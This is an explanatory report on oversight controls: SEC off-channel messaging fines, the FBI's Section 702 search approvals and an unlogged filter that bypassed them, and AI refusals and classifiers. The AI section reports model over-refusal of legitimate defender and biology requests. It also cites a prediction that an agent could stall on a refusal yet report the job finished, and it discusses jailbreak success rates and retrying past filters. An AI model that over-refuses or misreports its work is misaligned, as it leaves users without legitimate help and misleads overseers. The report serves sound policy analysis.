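In December 2021 the brokerage arm of JPMorgan Chase agreed to pay $200 million to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission over such messages. In September 2022 the SEC fined 16 large Wall Street firms a combined $1.1 billion. By late 2024 it had charged more than 100 firms and collected over $2 billion in penalties. Investigators asked the firms to examine the personal phones of a sample of their staff, and found the practice at every level, including among the supervisors who were supposed to prevent it.

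The missing messages also damaged unrelated investigations. JPMorgan had answered earlier document requests in those cases without searching its employees' phones, so investigators received records that looked complete but were missing messages.

These cases show that a firm can record its official channel diligently and still miss a good part of what its staff say. They are weaker evidence that the recording drove people to the other apps. Most of the messages were probably harmless, and a banker whose client writes on WhatsApp will naturally reply there. Regulators fined the firms for failing to keep records and didn't have to prove that anybody was hiding something. Littlejohn's case is better evidence of deliberate avoidance. He chose the private website because he knew that the IRS was watching for large transfers.

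The gap may leave traces in the log, such as a recorded message that ends with "text me" or a trader's silence in office chat on the busiest day of the quarter. Firms can also reward people for admitting violations, as the SEC did when it imposed no penalty on Qatalyst Partners, an investment bank that found the problem itself, reported it and fixed it. Firms that waited for the regulator to ask paid millions.

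## What changed when the FBI required approval before a search?

The FBI broke its rules on searching intercepted communications for information about Americans much less often after it added controls that apply before a search. Until 2021 it relied mostly on logs, outside reviewers and recorded reasons for searches, while employees ran tens of thousands of improper searches. The strictest new control, which requires an attorney to approve every search for information about an American, began in April 2024, after most of the improvement. By then the number of searches had fallen so far that some officials feared the FBI would miss threats.

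### What the rules allow

Section 702, which Congress added to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 2008, lets the government collect calls, emails and other messages from American communications companies without a court order for each target. The targets must be foreigners whom the government reasonably believes to be abroad. There were about 350,000 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article from the news site anoni.net. The FBI receives only the communications of targets relevant to its full national security investigations, who made up about 3.7% of all targets in 2024.

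Foreign targets also talk to people in the United States, so the collection contains Americans' messages. FBI employees can look for these by typing in an American's name, phone number or email address, and they don't need a warrant. (The legal term is *U.S. person*, which includes permanent residents.)

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which works mostly in secret, reviews the rules for these searches every year. A search has to pass three tests:

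1. The user must be looking for foreign intelligence.
2. The user must have specific facts suggesting that the search is likely to find some.
3. The search must be narrow enough not to bring up a lot of unrelated material.

Suppose intercepted messages show that a foreign hacking group has written to a hospital's network administrator. An agent then has a specific reason to search for the administrator's email address. Searching for all 2,000 hospital employees to see what turns up would fail the second test and probably the third. The second test also gives a reviewer something to check, unlike the one-word reasons in many police logs.

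### Logs and reviews did not stop the violations

Most of the public evidence on these searches comes from the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025), which Congress ordered when it renewed the law in 2024. Justice Department lawyers who reviewed the FBI's searches found no significant problems for the first several years after 2008. From about 2016 they found a rising number of violations and blamed many of them on "fundamental misunderstandings" of the standard.

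A bulk search tool multiplied these mistakes because it let an employee search for a long list of names or addresses under a single justification, for example to check a group of people for anything suspicious. One bad decision could produce thousands of improper searches.

In October 2018 the court ruled that the FBI's handling of these searches violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches. It also criticized the FBI for not recording why employees searched for Americans. The other agencies with access to the data already recorded this.

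The FBI changed its systems in 2019. Users now had to mark whether a search term referred to an American. If it did, they had to pick a reason from a menu or type one before they could read the messages. In 2020 the FBI set up an Office of Internal Auditing as well. Even so, reviewers found that employees had searched for:

- people arrested during the protests of summer 2020;
- suspects in the January 6, 2021 attack on the Capitol;
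- more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign;
- members of Congress.

All of these searches lacked the specific facts that the second test requires. Reviewers also found more than 60,000 mislabeled searches in 2021, and in over 90% of them the user had failed to mark an American as an American. In September 2021 the court called the problems "substantial and persistent". It doubted that choosing a reason from a menu amounted to a written statement of facts. The same objection applies to the menu of offense types in Flock's police cameras.

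Deterrence was unlikely to work because many users thought their searches were allowed. Others didn't know they were searching the data, because the FBI's systems included it in every search unless the user opted out. The FBI had no set scale of penalties for careless searches until 2023, and reviewers could read only a fraction of the searches.

### What the FBI changed from 2021

| Date | Change |
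|---|---|
| June to August 2021 | Searches leave out Section 702 data unless the user asks to include it |
| June 2021 | An FBI attorney must approve any bulk search of 100 or more terms |
| Fall 2021 | Users must type the facts behind a search for an American before reading the results |
| March 2022 | The deputy director must approve searches for politicians and journalists, and an attorney those for religious organizations |
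| June 2023 | Escalating penalties for negligent searches |
| September 2023 | Users must type the facts before the search runs, and an attorney must approve every bulk search |
| April 2024 | An attorney must approve every search for an American |

The first change mildly restricts capability, since the data is absent unless a user asks for it. The September 2023 change closed a loophole that had let some users read results without entering a reason.

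The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act required the 2024 approvals and wrote most of the earlier changes into law. It also required the Justice Department to review, within 180 days, every search for an American, and it banned searches made only to find evidence of ordinary crime, with a few exceptions. The law allows a supervisor to approve a search, but the FBI has so far let only attorneys do it. Users can search without approval if doing so could help avert a threat to life or serious injury.

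A user who wants to search for an American now fills out a form with the supporting facts and sends it to an attorney. Once the attorney agrees, the user chooses to include Section 702 data, marks the search term as an American's, types in the facts, and enters the attorney's name and the date of approval. Justice Department lawyers start reviewing each week's searches the following week, and FBI auditors check them too. Every logged search is reviewed, and the system has a scale of penalties.

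### What the reviewers found

The share of reviewed searches that failed the legal standard fell from about 9.4% in 2021 to 3.1% in 2022, and to less than 1% in the year after April 2024.

In that last year the reviewers examined about 9,089 searches for Americans and found that 127 (1.4%) broke a rule. Of these, 68 failed the legal standard:

- In 37, the user had mistyped the search term. A misspelled email address counts as a violation because the user has no reason to search for whoever owns it.
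- In 13, the search was too broad, nearly always because the user forgot to apply a limit that the approved request had included, such as a particular type of case.
- In 18, the user did not have enough facts to justify the search.

About 0.2% of the searches lacked a factual basis. Another 49 searches met the standard but lacked an attorney's approval, and 23 of those took place in the first two months of the new rule.

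Reviewers traced tens of thousands of improper searches from 2019 through 2021 to bulk searches. Since September 2023, when attorneys began approving all bulk searches, reviewers have found two improper ones. But employees also ran far fewer bulk searches, with 170 approved jobs in the year from March 2022 and about 30 in the 21 months from September 2023. The FBI also removed Section 702 data in September 2023 from the multi-database system where employees had run many of the earlier bulk searches. This may explain part of the drop.

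### Why the totals mislead

Supporters of the reforms often cite the fall in the total number of searches for Americans. The figures through 2023 and 2024 come from the inspector general, and the last figure comes from *Section 702 by the Numbers* (2026), a government fact sheet.

| Year | Searches for Americans |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
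| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

The fact sheet's headline figure is a 94% drop in searches from 2022 to 2025. The drop from 2021 is larger, but 2021 is a poor baseline because most of that year's increase came from bulk searches in a single investigation into foreign hackers trying to break into American infrastructure. Many earlier searches were also accidental, because the systems included the data by default.

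The published totals leave out repeated searches for the same term, so they understate how many searches employees ran. The reviewers' count of 9,089 includes repeats and covers a slightly different twelve-month period than the published total of 5,518.

The fall in the total is also weak evidence of less misuse. According to the Justice Department's *FBI Remedial Measures Produce ~98% Query Compliance Rate*, more than 99% of the searches that its lawyers reviewed from 2023 met the legal standard. If the year's 57,094 searches for Americans were typical of those, at least 56,000 were lawful. The total then fell by more than 51,000 in a year, so nearly all of the searches that disappeared must have been lawful. Lawful searches are not always useful, though, and many return nothing.

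The totals also depend on users labeling their searches correctly. Reviewers checked 10,667 searches that users had marked as not concerning Americans and found that 64 (0.6%) actually did. A single employee working from outdated guidance caused more than half of these errors. But the approval rule gives users more reason to mislabel a search, because marking an American as a foreigner avoids the need for an attorney's approval and a written reason, and reviewers check only a sample of searches for foreigners.

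### Which change made the difference?

The inspector general did not try to measure the effect of any single reform because the FBI adopted so many in so few years. The reforms' dates still allow a rough separation of their effects.

Leaving the data out by default probably did the most to reduce searches. In April 2022 the court noted a "precipitous decline" in searches for Americans and said this change was the only apparent explanation. The change also ended most violations by people who had not known they were searching the data.

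The failure rate also fell early. The FBI's auditors found that 82% of 2,159 searches from April 2020 through March 2021 met the standard, compared with 96% of 558 searches from July 2021 through March 2022. (Both samples also included searches of communications that the FBI had collected under other parts of FISA.) Most of that improvement came before the FBI had penalties or required approval for ordinary searches, but after the new default, the approval of large bulk searches and, for part of the period, the typed reasons and new guidance.

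By 2023 more than 99% of reviewed searches met the standard. In the year after attorneys began approving every search for an American, 99.3% did. The figures are not fully comparable, because the first covers a sample of all kinds of searches and the second covers every search marked as concerning an American. Still, requiring approval for every such search could have raised the rate only slightly.

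The approval rule also cannot explain most of the drop in searches between 2023 and 2024. The FBI ran 5,518 searches in the 2024 count, which covered December 2023 through November 2024. The rule did not start until April 20. Even if employees had run all 5,518 searches before that date, the monthly rate would already have been 75% below the 2023 average. The more likely causes are the penalties of June 2023 and the changes made that September.

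The disciplinary process seems to have caught little misconduct. Between June 2023 and November 2024 the FBI decided more than 800 disciplinary matters over improper searches and found negligence in six. Five of the employees had given no thought to whether their searches met the standard. The sixth had marked an American as a foreigner to avoid typing a reason before reading the results. The FBI classed this as negligence, although it seems closer to deliberate evasion. All six lost access until they had completed more training. The FBI referred one other employee, who had searched for journalists without approval, for investigation of possible intentional or reckless misconduct.

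If only a handful of those cases were negligent, the rest were mostly honest mistakes, which penalties rarely prevent. The penalties may still have made people more careful about applying the standard, as the inspector general believes. But the default setting, the typed reasons and the attorneys all help prevent honest mistakes, so they suited the FBI's problem better.

Approval seems more valuable for the most sensitive searches. Paul Abbate, the FBI's deputy director until January 2025, closely reviewed requests to search for politicians and journalists. He turned down several because they would look bad or the FBI could get the information in a less intrusive way, and he sent others back to be narrowed. The reviewers found no sensitive search in the following year that failed the legal standard. An improper search for a senator can do much more harm than one for an unknown person, so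 a slower check is easier to justify.

The FBI could require approval for every search only because it had already cut the number of searches. The 9,089 searches in the reviewed year come to about 36 per working day, fewer than the overseers of the Treasury's payment data handled. If each search took an hour to prepare and approve, the work would occupy about five full-time staff. At the 2021 volume, the same procedure would have needed more than 1,600 staff.

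### What the approvals cost

Several FBI and Justice Department officials told the inspector general they were very concerned about the decline in searches. They feared that employees were not running searches they should run and that the FBI could miss signs of a threat. The inspector general's report gives no example of a threat the FBI missed for this reason, and nobody has analyzed why the number of searches fell.

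The witnesses offered three explanations: the paperwork, repeated questions from auditors, and fear of discipline. Many searches return nothing, so even a modest burden can make one seem pointless. According to one account, some users decide that searching isn't worth the effort.

Employees feared losing access over a bad search, which they called "FISA jail". There were only six findings of negligence, but most users probably knew somebody who had gone through the disciplinary process, because between 1,500 and 2,500 people searched the data in a year and the FBI handled more than 800 disciplinary matters in 17 months. Some waited months for a decision. The FBI can suspend an employee's access while it investigates, which penalizes anyone whose work depends on the data, even if the investigation ends well. According to the inspector general, the FBI can waive the suspension for a typing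 error, although the government's fact sheet describes suspension as immediate for everyone involved.

Of the employees the inspector general interviewed, none who ran searches themselves said they were reluctant to do so. They had heard about the reluctance from colleagues. The fear may be mostly rumor, or people may be slow to admit to an investigator that they avoid part of their job. In anonymous surveys at Norwegian hospitals, some staff admitted that the log had kept them from reading records they needed.

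Most witnesses said attorneys handled ordinary approvals promptly, although some field offices had a heavy load. One mid-sized office has required written reasons and an attorney's approval for every Section 702 search since June 2023, including searches for foreigners. Its agents like this because the record protects them if somebody later questions a search. Sensitive requests took much longer, and some waited weeks or months for the deputy director's approval.

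A practice system and a risk-scoring tool might reduce the fear. Almost every witness wanted a practice version of the system, where new users could try out searches without risking a violation, but the FBI's aging main system cannot support one. The audit office has built a tool, planned for release in August 2025, that rates a proposed search as low, medium or high risk and explains why. Some witnesses worried that users would drop a legitimate search because the tool rated it high risk, when they could have fixed the problem or asked an attorney.

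The FBI could measure the loss directly by asking experienced attorneys to read a sample of closed investigations, list the Section 702 searches that the facts would have supported, and compare that list with the searches agents ran. It could then compare the rate of missed searches with the rate of improper ones.

### The searches that nobody counted

The reviewers could judge only the logged searches. The Justice Department's lawyers get weekly logs from the FBI and cannot access the systems themselves, and the inspector general relied on the lawyers' judgments without examining individual searches. The lawyers' figures are more believable because they reported most of the earlier violations to the court themselves. But around August 2024 they learned of a function whose use the logs did not record.

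The function was a filter in the FBI's main system. A user looking through a foreign target's communications could open a list of everyone who had been in contact with the target, choose one person, and see only that person's messages with the target. If the user chose an American, this was in effect a search for that American, made without an attorney's approval, a written reason or an entry in the log.

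The Justice Department's lawyers concluded that using the filter counted as a search. They had the FBI switch it off in early 2025 and allowed it back later that year, after the FBI had changed it to log each use and ask for the usual approvals. The lawyers also told the court that the filter only narrowed results the user could already read, so if the original search was proper, most of the filtered results probably met the standard too. This is a reasonable argument that the filter did little harm. But an analyst is much more likely to read an American's messages if one click separates them from thousands of others, and Congress wrote the approval rule to control searches that pick out a particular American.

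Nobody can reconstruct how often employees used the filter to find Americans. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), a brief from an advocacy group that wants a warrant requirement, argues that the official total for 2024 is therefore incomplete and that nobody should take the high compliance rate for that period at face value. That rate, 98.6%, does cover only logged searches. The lawyers found no sign that anyone had used the filter to look for politicians or journalists, but without records they could not rule it out. Nobody can tell whether some employees switched to the filter to avoid the approval form, as bankers could avoid recorded channels by using WhatsApp.

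A second ruling, a classified opinion the court issued on March 17, 2026, suggests that the problem did not end there. It found compliance problems with filtering tools, according to Mother Jones' *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law* (2026). The Brennan Center, citing reports in The New York Times and The Washington Post, writes that the FBI had been using another, similar filter, apparently with the Justice Department's approval. The National Security Agency and the CIA reportedly had comparable tools. If these reports are right, the totals for 2025 are incomplete as well.

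The ruling is still secret, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the violations were. In April, Sen. Ron Wyden's office wrote that the administration had not fixed the problems and was considering an appeal. Wyden, an Oregon Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, has long opposed the program in its current form. The committee's leaders from both parties asked the administration to release the ruling by May 15, but it did not. The legal deadline for declassifying the ruling passed in September, according to *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026).

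### Weaker auditors and sensitive searches

The FBI has also downgraded its audit office. An assistant director, one of the FBI's senior executives, led it from 2020. In March 2025 the office's employees learned that it would become part of the FBI's Inspection Division, and its head resigned the next month. An acting section chief has run it since. The unit that audits national security work had three FBI employees, three contractors whose contract was due to end in 2026, and more than a dozen vacancies.

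The loss matters less while Justice Department lawyers outside the FBI also review every search marked as concerning an American. But the legal requirement for this review was due to end on April 20, 2026. The inspector general recommended continuing the review after that, and the FBI agreed to keep working with the lawyers.

The FBI rejected another recommendation, to keep a record of requests that the deputy director turns down, arguing that this would take resources without protecting anyone's privacy. The inspector general answered that a spreadsheet would be enough, and the number of requests seems small enough for that. Without a record of refusals, an auditor cannot tell a strict approver from one who approves everything. This matters more when the approver changes. Dan Bongino took over as deputy director in March 2025 and declined the inspector general's request for an interview.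 The law bars political appointees from approving sensitive searches. The FBI did not treat Bongino as a political appointee because it had appointed him to a career post, although he was not a career employee.

Users labeled 1,075 of the 9,089 reviewed searches, or about 12%, as sensitive. That share is surprisingly large, but the inspector general gave no earlier figure, so it is unclear whether such searches have increased. The label also covers more than politics and the press. Users applied it to many searches under a catch-all category for anything FBI or Justice Department leaders ought to know about.

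### The law after June 2026

Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026, but collection and searches continue. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that any authorization the court had already granted stays in force under the old law until it runs out. The court reportedly granted a one-year authorization in March 2026, which lasts until March 17, 2027, so the approval rule should still apply for now. After that date, unless Congress acts, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

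Some members of Congress want to restore the program before the new Congress takes office in January by attaching it to the annual defense bill. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, has said that waiting would produce "a very different 702" (Baratta 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Wyden and other critics oppose a renewal without major reforms (Sledge 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). One bill would require a warrant before a search for an American. In mid-November, Congress had not decided whether to include the program in the defense bill.

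A warrant requirement would move pre-approval from an FBI attorney to a judge. At the 2025 rate, judges would receive about 30 requests per working day, unless Congress exempted some kinds of search. The delays that now affect sensitive requests could spread to ordinary ones, and agents might search even less. The rule would also need to count filtering as a search. Otherwise an analyst could still open a foreign target's messages, pick an American from the list of contacts, and read their exchange without asking a judge.

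## What do refusals and capability limits in AI models prevent, and what do they cost legitimate users?

Refusals keep some dangerous answers from people who use AI models through a company's service, but published tests give only a rough idea of how many. Refusals also turn away honest users, above all security defenders and biologists, because a request to study an attack or a disease can look much like a request to cause one. An AI model or filter usually has only the user's words to go on, whereas an FBI attorney who approves a search can compare it with the case behind it.

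### Four ways to say no

To train a model to decline requests, developers usually start from a written policy that separates allowed from forbidden requests, according to Linder and colleagues. People and AI systems then produce examples that apply the policy, and the developer trains the model on them. The model learns a general tendency rather than a list of rules, so it may decline a harmless request that resembles a harmful one.

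Classifiers are separate from the model. One can check the request before the model answers, and another can check the answer before the user sees it. If either classifier's score is too high, the service refuses or sends the request to a less capable model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes its classifiers' rules in a document it calls a constitution, and can revise the rules without retraining the model.

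Developers can reduce how much a model needs to refuse by removing dangerous material from its training data. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, give the example of image generators such as Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers filtered explicit images out of the training set. This works best when the dangerous ability is separate from the useful ones, and in biology it often isn't. Developing a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from toxins in snake venom.

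An operator can also limit the tools and data that a model can reach. As Rescorla (2026) explains in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, a program around the model sends it a list of available tools, the model replies with the name of one, and the program runs it. If the operator leaves out the tool that exports customer records, no wording of a request can make the model export them. Rescorla, a security engineer, advises designers to assume that the model itself is as malicious as possible and to limit the damage it can do by restricting its tools.

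These methods differ in whether they can take account of who is asking.

| Method | Can it use the requester's identity? |
|---|---|
| Training the model to decline | Barely. The model sees "I am authorized" as text that anyone can type, unless the operator adds verified details. |
| Classifiers | Yes, if the provider links the filter's settings to the user's account. |
| Leaving knowledge out of training | No. Everyone who uses the model gets the same gap, so the developer would need a second model for trusted users. |
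| Limiting tools and data | Yes. The user's login can decide what the model may reach. |

Anthropic has varied its filters by customer. In June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and also made Mythos 5, a version without the strict biology and cybersecurity safeguards, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #75*. Programs that relax refusals for vetted users depend on being able to vary filters in this way.

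### How much do they block?

In early 2025, Anthropic published one of the fuller tests of classifiers, using 10,000 computer-generated attacks against a Claude model. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time without classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. On a sample of ordinary traffic, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points. They added about 24% to the cost of running the model.

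A 4.4% success rate for attackers is good protection against a fixed set of attacks, but a person can keep trying. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, someone who made 50 attempts would get through at least once about 89% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because a filter that recognizes one attack will often recognize a similar one. Fifty blocked requests from one account would also give the provider a good reason to investigate the account.

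A more recent figure comes from a check that runs after the model has answered, so it doesn't block anything. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic adds a short instruction after each of Claude's responses, asking the model to judge whether the conversation was harmful. On Claude Fable 5, this check flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. It wrongly flagged 1% of the rest. These figures don't account for harmful conversations that both the check and the classifier missed.

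A 1% false-positive rate would be far too high for a filter that refuses requests. Suppose a service handles a million conversations and 100 of them are harmful. A filter that catches 78% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would block 78 harmful conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones, or roughly 128 harmless conversations for each harmful one. Filters that block therefore need much lower false-positive rates than filters that only choose conversations for a reviewer to read, and developers usually get a lower rate by letting more misuse through.

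A filter also has to be switched on to prevent misuse. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. The contractors were authorized to use the models, and a test of the classifiers' accuracy would not have revealed the gap.

Some people doubt that a filter can separate good from bad requests in computer security. A few days after Fable 5's release, the US government ordered restrictions on the model, and the administration said it could return once Anthropic had fixed a weakness in its safeguards. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *AI #173* that no fix was possible, because a model that is good at writing secure code can also find insecure code. In his view, Anthropic could stop users from getting around the classifiers only by allowing similar requests or by removing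 much of the model's programming ability. Fable 5 was in use again by August. Mowshowitz's argument holds for skills, but it doesn't rule out refusing particular acts, such as attacking a named company's server.

By November, Anthropic had judged its misuse classifiers inadequate for its next models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused general release of new frontier models (its most capable ones) until it could improve the classifiers. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes his statement that they were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. The company also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring.

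Johnson reports a delay of six weeks, which Amodei said the company could extend if it was not satisfied with its safety and security progress by January. The pause restricts capability for the whole public, and its burden on legitimate users will not appear in any false-refusal rate because people can't send requests to a model they don't have. It suggests that Anthropic considers weak filters on a strong model worse than a delay. Anthropic gave up revenue by waiting, which makes that judgment more convincing than a statement of principle, although the public still has no figure for how far the filters fell short.

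### What refusals cost security defenders

The most detailed measurement of false refusals in computer security comes from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which teams of students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 2,390 exchanges in which the students asked an AI model for help. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them, counting vague answers and advice to consult a professional as well as outright refusals.

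The rate depended heavily on the task.

| Defensive task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (closing weaknesses before an attack) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Refusal rates also varied by model, from 6.6% of requests for the downloadable Llama 3.3 to 10.2% for GPT-4o and 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All three date from 2024, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current models.

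The models refused 30.5% of requests with words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the others. But the percentages imply that only about 120 of the 2,390 requests contained such words, so roughly seven out of eight refusals were of requests without them. When Campbell and colleagues tried to predict refusals from a list of features, the suspicious words did little better than guessing, while a numerical summary of the whole request's meaning did well. The models seem to have reacted to a request's overall resemblance to an attack, which a defender cannot avoid by choosing words more carefully.

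Telling the model about the competition or the defensive role didn't help. Models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorization, against 11.6% of the rest. People may be more likely to explain themselves when they ask for something sensitive, which could account for part of the gap, but rewording the same requests to remove the claim of authorization still lowered the refusal rate to 13.7%. The models may have learned to distrust the claim because dishonest users often make it too. The paper also reports a 50% refusal rate for requests with both a suspicious word and a claim of authorization, but by the same arithmetic that figure is based on only about ten requests.

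People whose requests are refused can rephrase them, search the web or do the work by hand, though a team under attack may not have time. An AI agent that depends on the model may have none of these options. Campbell and colleagues warn that a defensive agent could hit a refusal halfway through a task, leave a system exposed and still report the job as finished. This is a prediction, since they studied people asking single questions rather than agents. The outcome was milder when Hugging Face met refusals during a break-in at the company, because it could move the work to other models.

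Newer models may refuse more, because they are more capable and their providers filter them more strictly. In the test of 1,290 security requests described earlier, GPT-6 Astra refused 865, or 67%. It isn't clear from that figure alone how many refusals were mistakes, since the requests could serve an attacker or a defender. Together, the two studies make a fair case that refusals hinder defenders, but neither measured how many attacks the refusals prevented, which a good comparison would also need.

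### What they cost biologists

Anthropic accepted a very high rate of false refusals in biology when it released Fable 5. Its classifiers sent almost all biology questions to Opus 5, an older and less capable model (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). This fallback, as Anthropic calls it, is milder than a refusal because the user still gets an answer, but someone who chose the stronger model for a hard problem gets the weaker model's attempt. Some users also reported that harmless requests had stopped their sessions mid-task.

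Over several weeks Anthropic rewrote the classifiers' rules, and in August it announced that biology fallbacks had dropped by about 85%. If the classifiers had caught nearly every biology question at first and the number of questions stayed the same, about 15% would still go to the weaker model. Everyday questions about symptoms or lab results now mostly get through, but virology and toxicology questions are still filtered. The restrictions now mainly affect researchers in those fields, who might also benefit most from the stronger model.

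Anthropic was this cautious because Fable 5 could beat experts on some biology tasks. It concluded from its own tests that the model could give a would-be bioweapon maker help "they could not find anywhere else". If that is right, one missed request could do more damage than a very large number of spoiled sessions. Outsiders have little evidence to check this claim against, because the company ran the tests and also decides how strict the filter should be.

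Even the provider sometimes cannot tell whether it has blocked the right person. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, 2026). The company could not determine whether the research had a legitimate purpose, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Possible Efforts to Build Biological Weapons* (2026), a summary of New York Times reporting. These cases may be successes or false refusals, and a count of blocked users does not distinguish between them.

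### When only permission separates a test from a theft

Linder and colleagues, most of whom work at the security company Irregular, designed a way to judge security requests by what they ask for rather than the reason the user gives. One of their examples is the full version of the cloud storage search mentioned earlier, which asks an AI agent to use a set of login details, download every file with a word like "password" in its name, and delete the last 24 hours of activity logs.

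A request to carry out the downloads and delete the logs is proper if it comes from a tester whom a company has hired to find out whether an intruder could do so unnoticed, and if the contract covers both actions. If the request comes from someone using stolen login details, it is the main part of a break-in. Security experts rated the request on the framework's five parameters.

| Parameter | Rating of this request | Where it helps | Where it runs out |
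|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution: how much of an attack the model would carry out | Meaningful | Separates doing the work from supplying a small part of it | An attack spread over many requests may look minor at each step |
| Offensive risk: how much harm could follow | Medium | Ranks the request below one that endangers lives | Assumes bad intent, so the hired tester's request gets the thief's rating |
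| Technical complexity: how much skill the answer demonstrates | Low to moderate | Shows that refusing denies a competent attacker little | Ignores how much this particular user could already do |
| Defensive benefit: how much the answer could improve security | Limited without more context | Makes the cost of a refusal visible | The benefit depends on whether the owner ordered the test |
| Expected frequency: how often honest users ask for this | Low | Draws attention to the log deletion, which is unusual in routine defense | Some honest work is rare, and experts judge from their own experience |

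The framework is better than a ban on whole topics. The paper compares two almost identical requests to make software start automatically, one on Windows computers and one on a type of Cisco network device. Three standard attack classifications put both in the same categories, but the experts rated the Cisco request as riskier, more difficult and less common among honest users. That gives a developer grounds to allow the Windows request and refuse the Cisco one.

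For the cloud storage request, however, the framework treats the tester and the thief the same under every setting, because its ratings ignore who is asking. This is deliberate, since a user's stated reason is easy to fake. A strict policy in the paper allows only requests with low risk and at least moderate defensive benefit, so it would refuse both, while a more permissive policy might help both. Linder and colleagues suggest giving verified users more freedom, but even a verified tester could point the agent at a company that never agreed to a test.

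An operator could do better by splitting the request. The model could list the matching file names without downloading anything, which would tell the tester most of what the company needs to know but give a thief much less than the files themselves. It could delete the logs only after the account's owner approves. The operator could also connect the agent only to accounts whose owners have signed a test agreement, so the system can verify permission. These controls take more work than a filter, and they suit a security company with dozens of clients better than a public chatbot with millions of users.

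The framework also required experts to label requests by hand, and they disagreed about how much skill some requests required. It gives the same rating to a model that explains an action and one that carries it out. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome* acknowledges that rating one request at a time is insufficient and cites GTG-1002, a real espionage campaign in which suspected state-backed attackers used Claude. A monitor that follows a whole conversation or account could catch more of this kind of misuse, but that again requires the provider to keep records.

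### Is restriction worth the cost?

Anderljung and Hazell made an early case for restricting what AI can do, when the best-known filters were crude. DALL-E 2, for example, refused to draw Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. They divide misuse into steps in which someone acquires the ability to do harm and uses it, the harm spreads, and society can then respond. Controls can act at each step, and Anderljung and Hazell concede that later controls are usually more precise because more facts are available by then. They think limits on the ability itself are justified when later controls would not work well enough, the harm is large, and the limit leaves most legitimate use alone.

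They express the choice as a ratio, which they call the misuse-use tradeoff:

tradeoff = (misuses / uses) × (harm per misuse / value per use) × (share of misuses caught / share of uses caught) × (effect on each misuse / effect on each use)

A result above 1 means that the restriction prevents more harm than it costs. (One sentence in the paper inverts part of the ratio, but the formula is clear.) With the figures from the earlier example, the ratio reaches 1 when a misuse does about $11,100 of harm, which is also the break-even point when audit deters nobody. The formula compares a restriction with doing nothing, so an operator who already has a working audit should count only the misuse that the audit fails to deter.

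Anderljung and Hazell use a drug-discovery model as their example of a justified limit. In 2021, researchers who wanted to show the danger had such a model search for toxic molecules, and within hours it proposed more than 40,000. Defending against a new poison is hard, and punishing the poisoner doesn't undo the harm. Anderljung and Hazell would keep the model on the developer's servers, hide its most toxic results from everyone except approved researchers, and log each user's requests. They don't expect this to stop everyone, but they argue that reducing the number of people who can cause such harm is worthwhile.

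Rescorla accepts that safeguards on hosted models are "modestly effective", but argues that it is impractical to prevent misuse by sophisticated users. Developers cannot make safeguards perfect because requests and answers are free text, and attackers keep improving their methods. Even if a filter were perfect, a determined attacker could download another model and retrain it to stop refusing, and nobody can recall a downloadable model after its release. He concludes that society should concentrate on what happens after a model is misused, by fixing vulnerable software, controlling the chemicals that go into weapons and screening orders for dangerous biological material.

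One reply is that switching to a downloadable model has drawbacks for an attacker. Rescorla himself notes that the attacker would have to supply the computers and accept somewhat weaker results. He estimates that the best Chinese models, which include the leading downloadable ones, have historically lagged by six months to a year, though he says some tests show a smaller gap. A well-funded group can manage that, but many individual customers with a grudge probably can't, or won't bother.

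The lag matters most for abilities that only the newest models have. If Fable 5 offers a weapon maker help that is unavailable elsewhere, the filter protects people until a downloadable model catches up. On Rescorla's figures, that might take less than a year, so refusal does little good unless people use the time to patch software or tighten controls on materials. For ordinary security tasks, downloadable models can already do much of the work. GLM 5.3 refused nothing in the earlier test, so refusing the same requests on a hosted model mostly inconveniences defenders.

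The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Like Rescorla, Anderljung and Hazell think controls on making and ordering dangerous chemicals probably matter more than controls on the AI. Rescorla agrees with them that safeguards on large public services are useful, for example because they can make explicit fake images harder to produce and share. They differ mainly on how much weight to give less skilled attackers, whom a refusal might stop, and nobody has a good count of these attackers.

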